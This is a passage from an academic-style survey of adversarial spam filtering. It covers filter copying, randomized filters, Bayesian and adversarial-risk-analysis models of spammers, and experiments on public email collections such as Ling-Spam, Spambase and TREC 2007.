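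An attack that needs only a polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. When the accepted region is convex, the number of queries that the method of Nelson and colleagues needs grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features, which for 1,000 features is about 10^15. If the blocked region is convex and the attacker's cost is straight-line distance, no method is efficient in the worst case. With 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum cost can take more than 10^37 queries. This doesn't protect the linear filters of Brückner and Scheffer, where the attacker's cost is squared distance, because the attacker can measure a linear filter's weights and calculate her best reply from them.

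### If the provider can learn it, so can the spammer

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that an attacker who sees enough of a filter's decisions can efficiently copy it as accurately as she wants. The result holds for a filter of any shape, as long as the provider chose it from an efficiently learnable class. A class is efficiently learnable if some algorithm, given a manageable amount of labelled mail from any source, almost always finds a filter nearly as accurate as the best in the class.

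In the proof, the attacker collects messages and labels each one with the filter's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. Then she runs the provider's own learning algorithm on them. The provider's filter is in the class and fits these labels perfectly, since it produced them. The algorithm finds a filter close to the best in the class, so the attacker's filter almost never disagrees with the provider's.

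This is consistent with the hardness results because the theorem concerns average agreement over ordinary mail, whereas Lowd and Meek's hard problem was to determine whether a word could matter in any message at all, including messages nobody would ever send. A copy that is right about 99% of ordinary mail may not be enough for a spammer, because disguised spam is not ordinary mail and the copy may be wrong about messages close to the threshold, where she wants hers to be. She also has to know the filter's class and get verdicts on a fair sample of the provider's mail, most of which belongs to other people.

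Vorobeychik and Li tested the theorem on the Enron emails, a standard public collection. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a support vector machine, and a simulated attacker then tried to copy each one by training the same algorithm on its decisions. The copies largely behaved as the theorem predicts. The support vector machine was easier to copy because it is the better learner and the attacker was using it too.

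### Tossing a coin between two filters

A provider can make copying harder by training two filters and choosing between them at random for each message. Let the worse filter have error rate ε₁ and the better one ε₂, let Δ be the share of mail on which they disagree, and let p be the probability of using the worse one. An attacker who fits a single filter to the decisions does best by copying whichever filter the provider uses more. Her copy is then wrong when the provider uses the other filter and the two disagree:

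attacker's error = Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

provider's error = p × ε₁ + (1 − p) × ε₂

Vorobeychik and Li give the attacker's confusion a weight β between 0 and 1, and let the provider choose p to maximise

β × attacker's error − (1 − β) × provider's error

The provider should use each filter half the time if β × Δ is greater than (1 − β) × (ε₁ − ε₂), and only the better one otherwise. If the error rates ε₁ and ε₂ are 6% and 4% and the disagreement Δ is 8%, the condition is 0.08β > 0.02(1 − β), which holds when β is above 0.2.

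At a weight of 0.19 the provider should never use the worse filter, and at 0.21 it should use it for half of all mail. No weight makes a 70–30 mix the only right answer. Vorobeychik and Li found this surprising, because in other security problems the best probabilities shift gradually. The jump occurs because, up to an even mix, the attacker's error rises four times as fast as the provider's. An even mix raises the provider's error from 4% to 5% and the attacker's from 0 to 4%. Using the worse filter a quarter of the time adds half a point to the provider's error and two points to the attacker's, which is the same ratio. If the provider finds that trade worthwhile, it should keep shifting mail to the worse filter until that filter handles half. At that point the attacker switches to copying the worse filter, and shifting more mail to it only helps her.

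Choosing the wrong policy near the jump at 0.2 does little harm, because the two policies are almost equally good there. Deciding what β should be is harder. Confusing the attacker is useful only if it makes her attacks fail, so Vorobeychik and Li also modelled the attacks themselves. If she crafts a single message to beat one of the filters, an even mix is best whatever the error rates, but the benefit can be small. In the example, her message always gets past the filter she targeted and gets past the other 92% of the time, so it succeeds 96% of the time against the mix. The benefit shrinks as the filters become more accurate, because two accurate filters seldom disagree.

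The provider should usually just run the better filter against attacks that spread over a broad range of messages. Vorobeychik and Li place spam closer to this kind of attack, and phishing aimed at a particular person closer to the opposite kind.

Their Enron tests agree with the formula. Splitting the features between two filters and using each one half the time clearly reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy. The advantage faded with more training mail because the two filters became more alike.

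### Limits on queries, noise and retraining

In all these theorems, the attacker gets immediate answers from a filter that doesn't change. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, lists what this leaves out. Queries use up resources and attract attention, so real attackers spread them over several accounts or send them slowly. Every query also has to be an actual email, and some combinations of features don't correspond to any email. The attacker may not even know which features the filter measures.

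A provider can watch for someone probing the filter. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes a defence for decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests. The defence tracks how many queries fall close to the tree's boundaries, and it blocked a known copying attack almost at once. An attacker can hide by mixing in harmless cover queries, and the tests included an attacker who sent 40 of these for every real query. At that ratio, the 3,083 queries in the table above would become about 126,000.

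Giving false answers works less well. Lowd and Meek note that if a filter errs at random, the attacker can repeat her query and average the results. If one answer in ten is wrong, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time, but the provider misdirects a tenth of its users' mail. Errors only near the threshold would do less damage, but the attacker could use them to locate the threshold. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) examines a defence against attackers who choose their queries strategically, and finds that it fails against ordinary learning from examples. It concludes that a defender may have to give up accuracy to prevent copying.

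Retraining was the only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found. Before retraining, the lists of best words reduced the amount of spam blocked, by 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for maximum entropy. They then added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, disguised the spam among them in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the attacker in this test kept using her old list, so the test didn't measure how soon she would find a new one. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster.

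Nelson and colleagues note that if the test messages end up in the training data, a filter that learns to treat all of them as spam may start to block legitimate mail that resembles them. An attacker could cause this on purpose.

### Whether to rely on secrecy

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy stole its design. Only the key, which is short and easy to replace, has to stay secret. Security engineers still use this rule, but a spam filter fits it badly because it has no key. The filter's weights are both its design and its secret, and an attacker can learn a little about them from every verdict. Retraining is the nearest thing to changing the key. Choosing at random between two filters also works somewhat like a key, since the attacker can know the odds without knowing which filter will be used next.

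Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give a game-theoretic argument for the rule. In their model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Some report what they find and others exploit it, and the exploiters tend to gain more. Closed systems are harder to examine, so they attract mainly the hackers with the most to gain. They prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

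The argument depends on volunteers who look for flaws and an owner who can fix what they report. It applies much better to bugs in a mail server's software than to a filter's list of innocent words. If a provider learns that "syllabus" helps spam get through, it can't fix the problem by dropping the word from the list, because students and teachers use it in legitimate email.

Preparing for a fully informed spammer can also mean blocking more legitimate mail. Suppose a provider wants to force spammers to add at least 100 words to get a typical blocked message through. Against naive Bayes, a spammer who guesses which words to add from news articles already needs 112, while one who has found the best words needs only 29. To make the informed spammer add 100, the provider would have to tighten the filter until typical spam was more than three times as far over the threshold, which would block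 a lot of legitimate mail. If most spammers are guessing, users would lose that mail for very little benefit.

Still, the informed spammer in that comparison needed only about 62,000 test messages, which a large campaign can easily send. A big provider should therefore expect somebody to have a good word list at any given time, and plan to make it useless quickly. This doesn't justify publishing the filter's weights. Kerckhoffs asked for systems that don't need secrecy, and a filter can meet that standard while keeping its weights private, so that each spammer has to send her own test messages.

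Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, objects to the rule itself. Cryptographers assume that the attacker will find any method of attack that exists, and they let her query the system without limit while the defender learns nothing about her. He proposes treating security as a game of incomplete information, in which the defender studies the attacker too. Her test messages are a good opportunity for this. Nelson and colleagues remark that their search method starts from the message the attacker most wants to deliver, which makes her intentions easier to guess. A provider that recognised her queries could see what she is selling and which changes she is willing to make. This would give it some evidence about her costs, which it otherwise has to assume.

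## Models that put probabilities on the attacker

A provider can rarely determine a spammer's costs exactly, but it may have evidence about which values are likely. It could use such evidence in the small game with one spam message, where tightening the filter by 3 points was best if delivery was worth 5 to the spammer, and leaving it alone was best if delivery was worth 10. Suppose the provider assigns probability q to a value of 5 and the remaining probability to a value of 10. If it leaves the filter alone, it loses 4 in either case. If it tightens by 3 points, it loses 3 when delivery is worth 5 and 7 when delivery is worth 10, for an average loss of 7 − 4q. The provider should therefore tighten only if q is above 75%.

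The provider no longer has to know the prize, but it needs a value for q. Several research groups have likewise replaced one requirement with another, each dropping a different part of the complete-information assumption.

### A prior on the attacker's costs

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, turned the prediction game into a Bayesian one. Their learner predicts a number, such as a spam score, and has a probability distribution, called a prior, over the parameters of the attacker's cost function. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, write her cost in the quadratic case as

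attacker's cost = Σ cᵢ (w·x′ᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here zᵢ is the score the attacker wants message i to get, and cᵢ is how much she cares about that score relative to the effort of changing the message. She knows every cᵢ, while the learner has only a prior over them. Her strategy is a rule that gives the altered messages for each possible set of cᵢ values. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the filter minimises the learner's average loss over the prior, given her rule, and her rule is a best response to the filter for every set of values.

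For quadratic costs, her best response closes a fixed fraction of the gap between a message's score and her target:

fraction closed = c‖w‖² / (1 + c‖w‖²)

Suppose a filter has ‖w‖² = 5 and gives a message a score of 2, while the attacker wants a score of −1. If c is 0.1, she closes a third of the gap and the message ends with a score of 1. If c is 10, she closes 98% of the gap and the score ends at about −0.94. A learner that assigns these two values equal probability predicts that she will close 66% of the gap on average. If it used the mean value of c, 5.05, it would predict 96%. Using the mean of c makes the attacker look much more aggressive than averaging her responses does, and the difference grows with the spread of the prior.

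According to Guo and colleagues, the conditions that Großhans and colleagues found for a unique equilibrium apply only to quadratic costs. The theorem by Guo and colleagues covers any smooth, convex costs, including the logarithmic ones in the Nash prediction game, but it requires strict monotonicity. To test for this, one compares two different pairs of strategies and multiplies each player's change in action by the change in that player's marginal cost. The sum of these products, averaged over the prior, must be positive for every such comparison. If it is, and the players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets of actions, there is exactly one Bayesian equilibrium. This requirement resembles the one that the flawed 2009 proof failed to establish, but adds an average over possible attackers. A provider would still have to check that its own cost functions meet it.

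Finding the equilibrium takes more work than in the Nash game because the learner needs a set of altered messages for every possible attacker. With 1,000 features, 2,000 training messages and 10 possible attackers, there are about 20 million unknowns. One of Guo and colleagues' algorithms picks an attacker at random at each step and updates only that attacker's messages and the filter.

For quadratic costs, they substitute the attacker's best response into the learner's cost and minimise the average over random draws from the prior. The attacker's response then changes with the filter, whereas in their definition of equilibrium the learner takes the attacker's rule as given. Strictly, this method therefore solves the game in which the learner commits first, which is a better fit for spam.

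They tested this program on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, using ten random splits with 500 messages for training and 500 others for testing. The program had lower prediction errors than ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), a Nash filter that used only the prior's mean, and the older algorithm of Großhans and colleagues. Ridge regression and the Nash filter did fairly well when the prior was narrow and poorly when it was wide, as the example above suggests.

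But the experiment drew the simulated attackers' costs from the learner's own prior, so it measures how much a correct prior helps, and a provider can't count on having one. The model also still assumes that the learner knows the form of the attacker's cost function and the scores the attacker is aiming for, and that the attacker finds her best reply.

### Several kinds of attacker

A provider may find it easier to list a few kinds of spammer than to specify a probability distribution over spammers' costs. Benjamin Roussillon and Patrick Loiseau take this approach in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*. In their model, each attacker belongs to one of a fixed number of types. The learner knows what each type gains and how common it is, but not which type it faces.

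Their model also removes an obstacle in the work of Dritsoula and colleagues, where an attacker kept her reward even when the defender caught her. Here the outcomes can be completely different. An attacker of type i gains Uᵢ if a message gets through and loses Lᵢ if the filter blocks it, and both amounts may depend on the message. If the filter blocks it with probability π, her average gain is Uᵢ − π(Uᵢ + Lᵢ). To keep that gain down to some level Gᵢ, the learner needs

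π ≥ (Uᵢ − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ + Lᵢ)

Suppose an advertiser gains 4 from a delivered message and loses 1 from a blocked one, while a fraudster gains 10 or loses 2. The filter has to block the message 60% of the time to hold the advertiser to an average gain of 1, and 50% of the time to hold the fraudster to 4. Blocking at 60% meets both limits and leaves the fraudster with 2.8. The learner chooses one G for each type by weighing the attackers' gains against the cost of blocking legitimate mail, and the same rule then gives a blocking probability for every message. The provider can then draw a random number between 0 and 1 and block every message whose probability is at least that high.

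This makes the problem much smaller, because the number of unknowns depends on the number of types rather than the number of possible messages. Roussillon and Loiseau also show how to train the filter on labelled data without knowing in advance how common each type is or what legitimate mail looks like. The provider still needs bounds on what each type can gain. The game also remains zero-sum apart from false alarms, an assumption that fits fraud better than spam.

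### Whether the prior has to be common knowledge

One objection to Bayesian games is that they only replace common knowledge of the spammer's prize with common knowledge of a probability, which is even harder to observe. Guo and colleagues recount that John Harsanyi proved in 1967 that a finite Bayesian game has an equilibrium if all the players share a prior and that prior is common knowledge. In the small spam game, a spammer who moves at the same time as the provider has to predict how strict the filter will be. That depends on q, so she has to know what the provider believes about her, and the provider has to know that she knows it.

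The objection is much weaker if the provider commits first. A spammer who can see the filter doesn't need to know the beliefs behind it, just as she doesn't need to know the provider's payoffs. The objection is also weaker in the game with several types, where the equilibrium filter is also the minimax filter, so its average guarantee holds even if the attackers know nothing about the prior and play badly. In both cases a wrong prior still hurts the provider. If it believes q is 80% when q is really 50%, it tightens the filter and loses 5 on average, instead of the 4 it would lose by leaving the filter alone.

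*Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) doesn't require players to know the distribution of types at the start, because they learn it over repeated rounds. It proves that each round has at most one equilibrium if, roughly, each player's own action affects that player's costs more than all the rivals' actions combined. The model still assumes equilibrium play, so each player's strategy has to be a best response to what the others will do with their own information.

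### Simulating the spammer's decision

Adversarial risk analysis is a way to advise one side, without solving for an equilibrium. It treats the opponent's action as uncertain and forecasts it by modelling the opponent's decision. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied it to the game of Dalvi and colleagues. They call the assumption of common knowledge unrealistic in security, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* explains that attackers try to hide information. The prior is the learner's alone, so the spammer needn't share it or know that it exists.

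The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary naive Bayes filter on clean mail, to estimate how often each message occurs among spam and among legitimate mail.
2. Choose probability distributions for what the spammer gains from delivery, what she loses when the filter blocks her, what a change costs her, how she feels about risk, and how likely she thinks the filter is to block each version of her message.
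3. Draw a value from each distribution and find the disguise that would then serve her best. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of draws in which she turns message x into x′ is the estimated probability of that disguise.
4. When a message x′ arrives, list every original that could lie behind it. Multiply the frequency of each original among spam by the probability from step 3, and add up the results.
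5. Use this sum in place of the old probability of x′ among spam, and choose the decision with the highest expected utility.

In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, every probability in step 3 is 0 or 1, because the learner can work out exactly what the spammer will do. Under that assumption, the odds that the advertisement disguised with "syllabus" and "attached" was spam were about 20 to 1. If the spammer uses this disguise in only 300 of the 1,000 simulations, the odds fall to about 6 to 1. A provider that considers a false positive ten times as bad as a miss would block the message at 20 to 1 but deliver it at 6 to 1.

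Uncertainty can also correct the older model's strangest advice, which was to deliver the advertisement if it arrived undisguised. Suppose the spammer sends it undisguised in 50 of the 1,000 simulations. The advertisement makes up 1 in 1,000 spam messages, so undisguised copies make up 1 in 20,000. If the same text makes up only 1 in a million legitimate messages, the odds are 50 to 1 and the filter blocks it. How well this works depends on whether the prior gives enough probability to spammers who don't bother to disguise their messages.

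The procedure needs a lot of computing. A message containing ten of the filter's words has 56 possible originals if the spammer may have added up to two of them, which means 56,000 simulations for one email. A message containing 200 of the words has more than 20,000 possible originals. Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work by checking only a random sample of the originals and stopping once the evidence for spam is strong enough. Sampling half the originals reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5% and typically halved the running time. Sampling a tenth reduced accuracy to 84.1%.

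### The spam experiment

Naveiro and colleagues also used Spambase, recording whether each of 54 words occurred in a message. They trained on three quarters of the mail and simulated an attack on the spam in the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. In the main test the spammer could add one word. She gained 5 if the message was delivered, lost 5 if it was blocked, and lost 0.5 for adding a word.

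The learner wasn't given these values, but its distributions for the attacker's gain and loss were centred on the true values, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and its range for the penalty per word was 0.4 to 0.6. The table gives the results for a learner that weights all correct decisions equally. The figures for naive Bayes on clean mail come from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and the last row uses a sample of half the originals.

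| Filter and attack | Accuracy | Good mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, one word added | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, one word added | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| Naive Bayes, up to two words added | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, up to two words added | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |

(Both papers print 0.680 for the share of good mail that naive Bayes blocked in the first two rows. That can't be right given the other figures, which fit 0.068.)

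The new filter did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unattacked mail, mostly because it blocked less legitimate mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that their model penalizes the spammer so little for each word that the spammer hardly ever sends a message unaltered. Like the filter of Dalvi and colleagues, theirs therefore tends to trust messages that look like undisguised spam. This keeps some legitimate mail from being blocked, but the simulated spammers nearly always altered their messages, so the experiment hardly tested the risk of letting unaltered spam through.

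Naive Bayes was also a weak baseline because it had not been trained on disguised spam. A filter retrained on disguised messages would have been a fairer comparison. On the Enron emails, adding two words got all the spam past naive Bayes, while the new filter missed 30.5% of it. But the new filter also blocked 13.2% of the legitimate mail, which no provider could accept.

### What happens when the prior is wrong

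The hardest distribution to choose in step 2 is the one for the spammer's beliefs about the filter. Naveiro and colleagues start from the learner's estimate of how likely a given text is to be spam, allowing for disguised spam. Suppose legitimate copies of the text make up 2 in 10,000 of all messages, and spam that already has this text or could be changed into it makes up 6 in 10,000. The estimate is then 6/8, or 75%. The learner assumes the spammer's estimate is around 75% and sets the spread of the distribution around that value with a number k between 0 and 1. For an estimate of 50%, a k of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and a k of 0.9 gives about 27.

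To test the method against wrong assumptions, they gave the simulated spammer beliefs that differed at random from the learner's central guess. They compared the probabilistic filter with a game-theoretic version that treated the guess as exact. When the spammer's beliefs were close to the guess, the two filters did about equally well, though a learner that assumed too much uncertainty did worse. When her beliefs were far from the guess, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy, while the probabilistic filter stayed above 89%. They repeated the test with errors in the guess spread evenly over an interval, because the original errors came from the same family of distributions that the learner assumed. The probabilistic filter's accuracy stayed above 87%.

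These results are useful, but the errors had no consistent direction: in both tests some spammers were too confident and others too cautious, with the learner's guess in the middle. A real prior is more likely to be wrong in the same direction for every spammer, for example because the provider underestimates how much spammers have learned from test messages. In both tests, the spammer's gains and costs also matched what the learner expected. The tests show that the filter can cope with scattered errors in the learner's beliefs, but not how a biased prior would affect it.

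### Where the chain of beliefs stops

A full model of the spammer's beliefs would also cover what she thinks the provider expects her to do, because she has to consider this to predict what the filter will block. The provider would need a distribution for those beliefs, which would depend on a further distribution, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues recommend stopping at the level where the provider has no more information, and using a distribution there that favours no particular answer. In their spam experiment, they stop after the first level and use the estimate described above.

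This is a fair reply to the objection about common knowledge, because the procedure doesn't require the two sides to agree about the prior or anything else. The chain of beliefs is now part of the provider's forecast instead of a condition the spammer has to satisfy. If the forecast is wrong, the filter does worse, but the method is still justified, whereas an equilibrium filter loses its justification when the spammer doesn't play that equilibrium.

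The modeller still has to choose where the chain stops. An assumption at the top can affect every forecast below it, just as behaviour at the first step of Rubinstein's electronic mail game determined everything after it. The shortcut in the experiment also brings back a little of what the method was meant to avoid, because centring the spammer's beliefs on the learner's own estimate assumes that the spammer understands the filter correctly on average.

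One practical advantage of adversarial risk analysis is that it produces a probability for every disguise, which a provider can check against the disguises it later catches. If the model predicts that 30% of a campaign will contain "syllabus" and only 2% does, the provider knows that its prior needs to change. The provider has no such way to check whether spammers know its prior.

### Guarding against her worst reply

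Some models keep the attacker's aims fixed but admit that she may have several equally good replies. David Benfield and colleagues, in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, start from the Stackelberg game of Brückner and Scheffer, where the squared distance guaranteed a single best reply. They remove that guarantee and solve

minimise over w: the largest F(w, θ) over all θ in S(w)

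F is the learner's loss, θ describes the attacker's choices, and S(w) is the set of the attacker's best choices against the filter w, all equally good for her. The problem is "bilevel" because finding S(w) is an optimisation inside another one, and "pessimistic" because the learner assumes the attacker picks the member of S(w) that hurts the learner most.

In this model, the attacker chooses how often each word appears in new spam instead of editing existing messages. The program then generates messages with roughly those frequencies, so she can't add a tenth of a word, as she could in the earlier model. Probabilities enter the model only through these word frequencies. The learner has no prior over the attacker's goals and is still given her cost function.

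That cost function doesn't include a penalty for rewriting a message, so the provider no longer has to guess ρ_A. It must instead choose the word frequencies from which the program starts and the amount of generated mail to add, and these choices now limit the attacker as the penalty did before. Benfield and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the starting frequencies. The program worked most consistently when these came from a sample of real training messages, so that the attacker began by modifying existing mail. The best amounts of generated mail were 5% or 7.5% of the number of spam messages in the training data, and the largest amounts usually gave the worst filters.

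The benefit of the extra pessimism is less clear. To prove that the attacker can have several best replies, Benfield and colleagues give two settings of the message generator that produce the same message. The learner loses the same amount either way, so guarding against the worse of the two makes no difference in this case. Other ties between best replies may matter more, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the worst reply, because it looks for a filter that satisfies conditions any solution must meet, and other filters can satisfy them too.

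They trained on the earliest 2,000 messages in a collection of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and tested on later years. Up to 2001, the new filter was generally no better than ordinary logistic regression, and often worse. In every year from 2003 on, the new filter beat Brückner and Scheffer's with at least one of the tested amounts of generated mail. This is encouraging because the later spam was not simulated to fit the model. But a provider would have had to pick the amount in advance, and the best amount varied from year to year.

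### Learning the costs from her replies

A provider that keeps running its filter can replace some of these guesses with observations. In the Stackelberg game with a linear attacker, every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ_A. If the squared weights add up to 4 and the scores of a known campaign fall by 0.8 after the provider installs the filter, ρ_A is 5.

The provider usually sees only the disguised messages, though, and can't tell how the originals would have scored. In 2018 Jinshuo Dong and colleagues studied a learner with the same problem. In each round the learner announces a linear classifier, and someone responds by changing their features. The learner never sees the original features or the cost of changing them. For a broad family of cost functions, the researchers found an efficient method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed classifier. Their comparison accounts for the fact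 that people would have responded differently to that fixed classifier, which an ordinary test on stored data can't do.

Roussillon and Loiseau also give a method for updating a filter from feedback after each decision. The method's extra loss compared with the best fixed choice doesn't depend on the number of possible messages. Naveiro and colleagues suggest using repeated play to update their distributions for the spammer's gains and beliefs, but leave this for later work.

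These methods rely on feedback instead of a good initial prior. The provider has to find out which delivered messages were spam and tolerate some bad filters while it learns. It also learns little about spammers who have given up, because they send nothing, and some of them may come back if it relaxes the filter. A patient spammer might hold back for a while to make her costs look high, and methods that assume she responds only to the current filter would then overestimate those costs.

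### Spammers who don't weigh the odds correctly

In all these models, the attacker still maximises something, though not necessarily her average profit. Naveiro and colleagues assume that she enjoys risk. They give a profit of m a utility of exp(0.5m), which grows faster as m rises, so a small chance of success attracts her more than its average value would justify.

With the payoffs in the experiment, a spammer who cared only about average profit would add a word whenever it reduced her chance of being blocked by more than 5 percentage points. For a risk-loving spammer, the reduction needed depends on how likely the message was to be blocked in the first place. If that chance was 90%, she adds the word even if it lowers the chance only to 86%. If it was 50%, the word has to lower it below 36%. She therefore puts more effort into messages that are almost certain to be blocked, and a provider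 that assumed she cared only about average profit would underestimate how often she disguises them.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, departs further from the usual assumptions. It describes people who give too much weight to small probabilities and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose a campaign costs 1 to prepare and has a 1% chance of earning 50. Its average return is 0.5, which is less than the cost, so a spammer who calculates correctly stays out. A spammer who treats 1% as 5% and feels the cost twice as strongly compares a gain of 2.5 with a loss of 2 and sends it. A filter just strict enough to deter the first spammer wouldn't deter the second.

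Such a model no longer assumes that the spammer calculates correctly, but it requires parameters for her mistakes as well as her costs. Quantal response adds only one parameter, because it treats her errors as random, while prospect theory adds several and predicts the direction of her errors. Researchers usually estimate these parameters from people's choices between gambles in a laboratory. A spammer who sends millions of messages and counts the sales gets much better feedback than those people do, and may have learned to judge small probabilities fairly well.

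## Experiments on stored mail

The theorems identify the best filter against a given spammer, and researchers have run several of these filters on collections of old messages. Some researchers altered the spam in a collection as the spammer in their model would, then counted how much of it each filter caught. Others left the messages unchanged, trained filters on the oldest ones and tested them on newer ones.

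### Twenty words against naive Bayes

Dalvi and colleagues ran their main test on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. They split the collection into ten parts and tested the filters on each part after training on the other nine. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each delivered message. Depending on the test, it lost 1 point for each added word, 0.1 for each added character or 1 for each synonym. The table gives the number of spam messages that got through when a false positive counted as ten times as bad as a miss.

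| Attack | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Twenty words were enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes. The filter then caught no spam and still blocked two legitimate messages, which made it worse than no filter. Under the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed about as much spam as naive Bayes did when nobody attacked. Synonyms were harder to counter. They got 314 more messages past naive Bayes, and the adversary-aware filter caught 244 of them.

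The adversary-aware filter blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages in the tests with added words, but a filter that wrongly blocks 1 in 800 would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for a false positive to 1,000, naive Bayes blocked one legitimate message, and that message accounts for about 60% of the adversary-aware filter's advantage against added words.

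The table omits a more important result, which is how the adversary-aware filter performs when nobody attacks. Without an attack, naive Bayes blocked 387 spam messages, all of which the word attack could disguise well enough to get through. The adversary-aware filter accepts undisguised messages that a spammer could have disguised, so it would deliver all 387 if they arrived unaltered. It would therefore miss about 480 of the 481 spam messages, compared with 94 for naive Bayes.

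A second collection had 789 spam messages and 642 announcements of conferences and jobs. Because more than half of it was spam, the attack pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero, while the adversary-aware filter still caught a large share of the spam. The results were only slightly worse when Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on this collection, to imitate a change in mail unrelated to filters.

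Legitimate mail is unusually easy to recognise in a collection that takes it all from one academic mailing list. A word like "phonology" is much stronger evidence that a message is legitimate there than any word would be in an ordinary inbox, so adding it helps a spammer. Fawcett reported doubts about whether mailing-list messages represent the mail most people get, and considered the question open. Researchers still use the collection, for example in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025), alongside three much larger ones.

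### Two lists of words that take turns

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, with the spammer again adding words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and added the words that this model rated most innocent. The learner then responded to these additions. The adversary-aware filter did clearly better than naive Bayes in every round, but its average utility kept alternating between two values.

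Suppose that "syllabus" and "seminar" are the most innocent words at the start. The spammer adds them to her messages, so they become common in spam, and the next model treats them as suspicious. She switches to "minutes" and "agenda". Her new spam no longer contains "syllabus" or "seminar", so the model trained on it rates them innocent again, and she goes back to them. She keeps alternating between the two pairs, and the filter's utility rises and falls as she does.

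This exact cycle depends on training each new model only on the latest round. If a filter were trained on two rounds together, its training data would have included spam with both lists. The spammer would then need a third list, and its words would be weaker because she had already used the best ones.

### What it costs to prepare for an attack

Brückner and colleagues also tested their filters on unaltered mail from four collections. The results show how much preparing a filter for attacks worsens its performance on such mail.

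| Collection | Messages | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 | Mail from an email provider |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 | Public mailing lists, with spam from an address set up to attract it |
| Private | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 | The researchers' own mail, including newsletters |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | April to July 2007 | A public test collection |

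They scored filters by the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two shares: the share of blocked messages that are spam (precision) and the share of spam that the filter blocks (recall). It is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

F = 2 × spam blocked / (2 × spam blocked + legitimate mail blocked + spam missed)

In each of 100 repetitions, the learner trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. The simulated spammer took another 400 messages from the same period and altered them according to the Nash equilibrium. The table compares ordinary logistic regression with the Nash version on these messages before and after the spammer altered them.

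| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, attack | Break-even probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 | 72% |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 14% |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 | 65% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 14% |

The last column is calculated from Brückner and colleagues' averages and does not appear in their paper. On the provider's mail, the Nash filter scores 0.033 lower than the ordinary one if nobody attacks and 0.013 higher if the spammer does. If the probability of attack is q, the expected loss from using the Nash filter is 0.033 × (1 − q) and the expected gain is 0.013 × q. These are equal when q is 0.033/0.046, or about 72%. Below that, the provider does better with the ordinary filter. On the mailing lists, the loss is only 0.003 and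 the gain is 0.018, so the Nash filter does better on average once an attack is more than about 14% likely. These differences are so small that, given rounding in the published scores, the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 19%.

The Nash version of the support vector machine has lower break-even points, at 59% for the provider's mail and 50% for the private mail. On TREC 2007 it scored slightly better than the ordinary support vector machine even without an attack.

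On the provider's mail, an F-measure of 0.957 corresponds to about 17 mistakes in 400 messages, and 0.924 to about 30. The F-measure counts a false positive (a blocked legitimate message) and a missed spam message as equally bad, and the published scores don't show how many of the 13 extra mistakes were false positives. If many were, a provider that considers a false positive ten times as bad as a missed spam message would need a much higher probability of attack than 72%.

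The ordinary filter also faced a milder attack than it might have, because the spammer at the equilibrium responds to the Nash filter. A spammer who responded to the ordinary filter could have done more damage, which would make the Nash filter worthwhile at a lower probability. In a similar run on the provider's mail, the equilibrium attack added about 23 words to each spam message and deleted about 31, yet ordinary logistic regression still caught most of the spam. In the test by Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer knew exactly which filter she had to beat and got everything through with at most 20 added words.

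### A filter tested on the attacker it assumes

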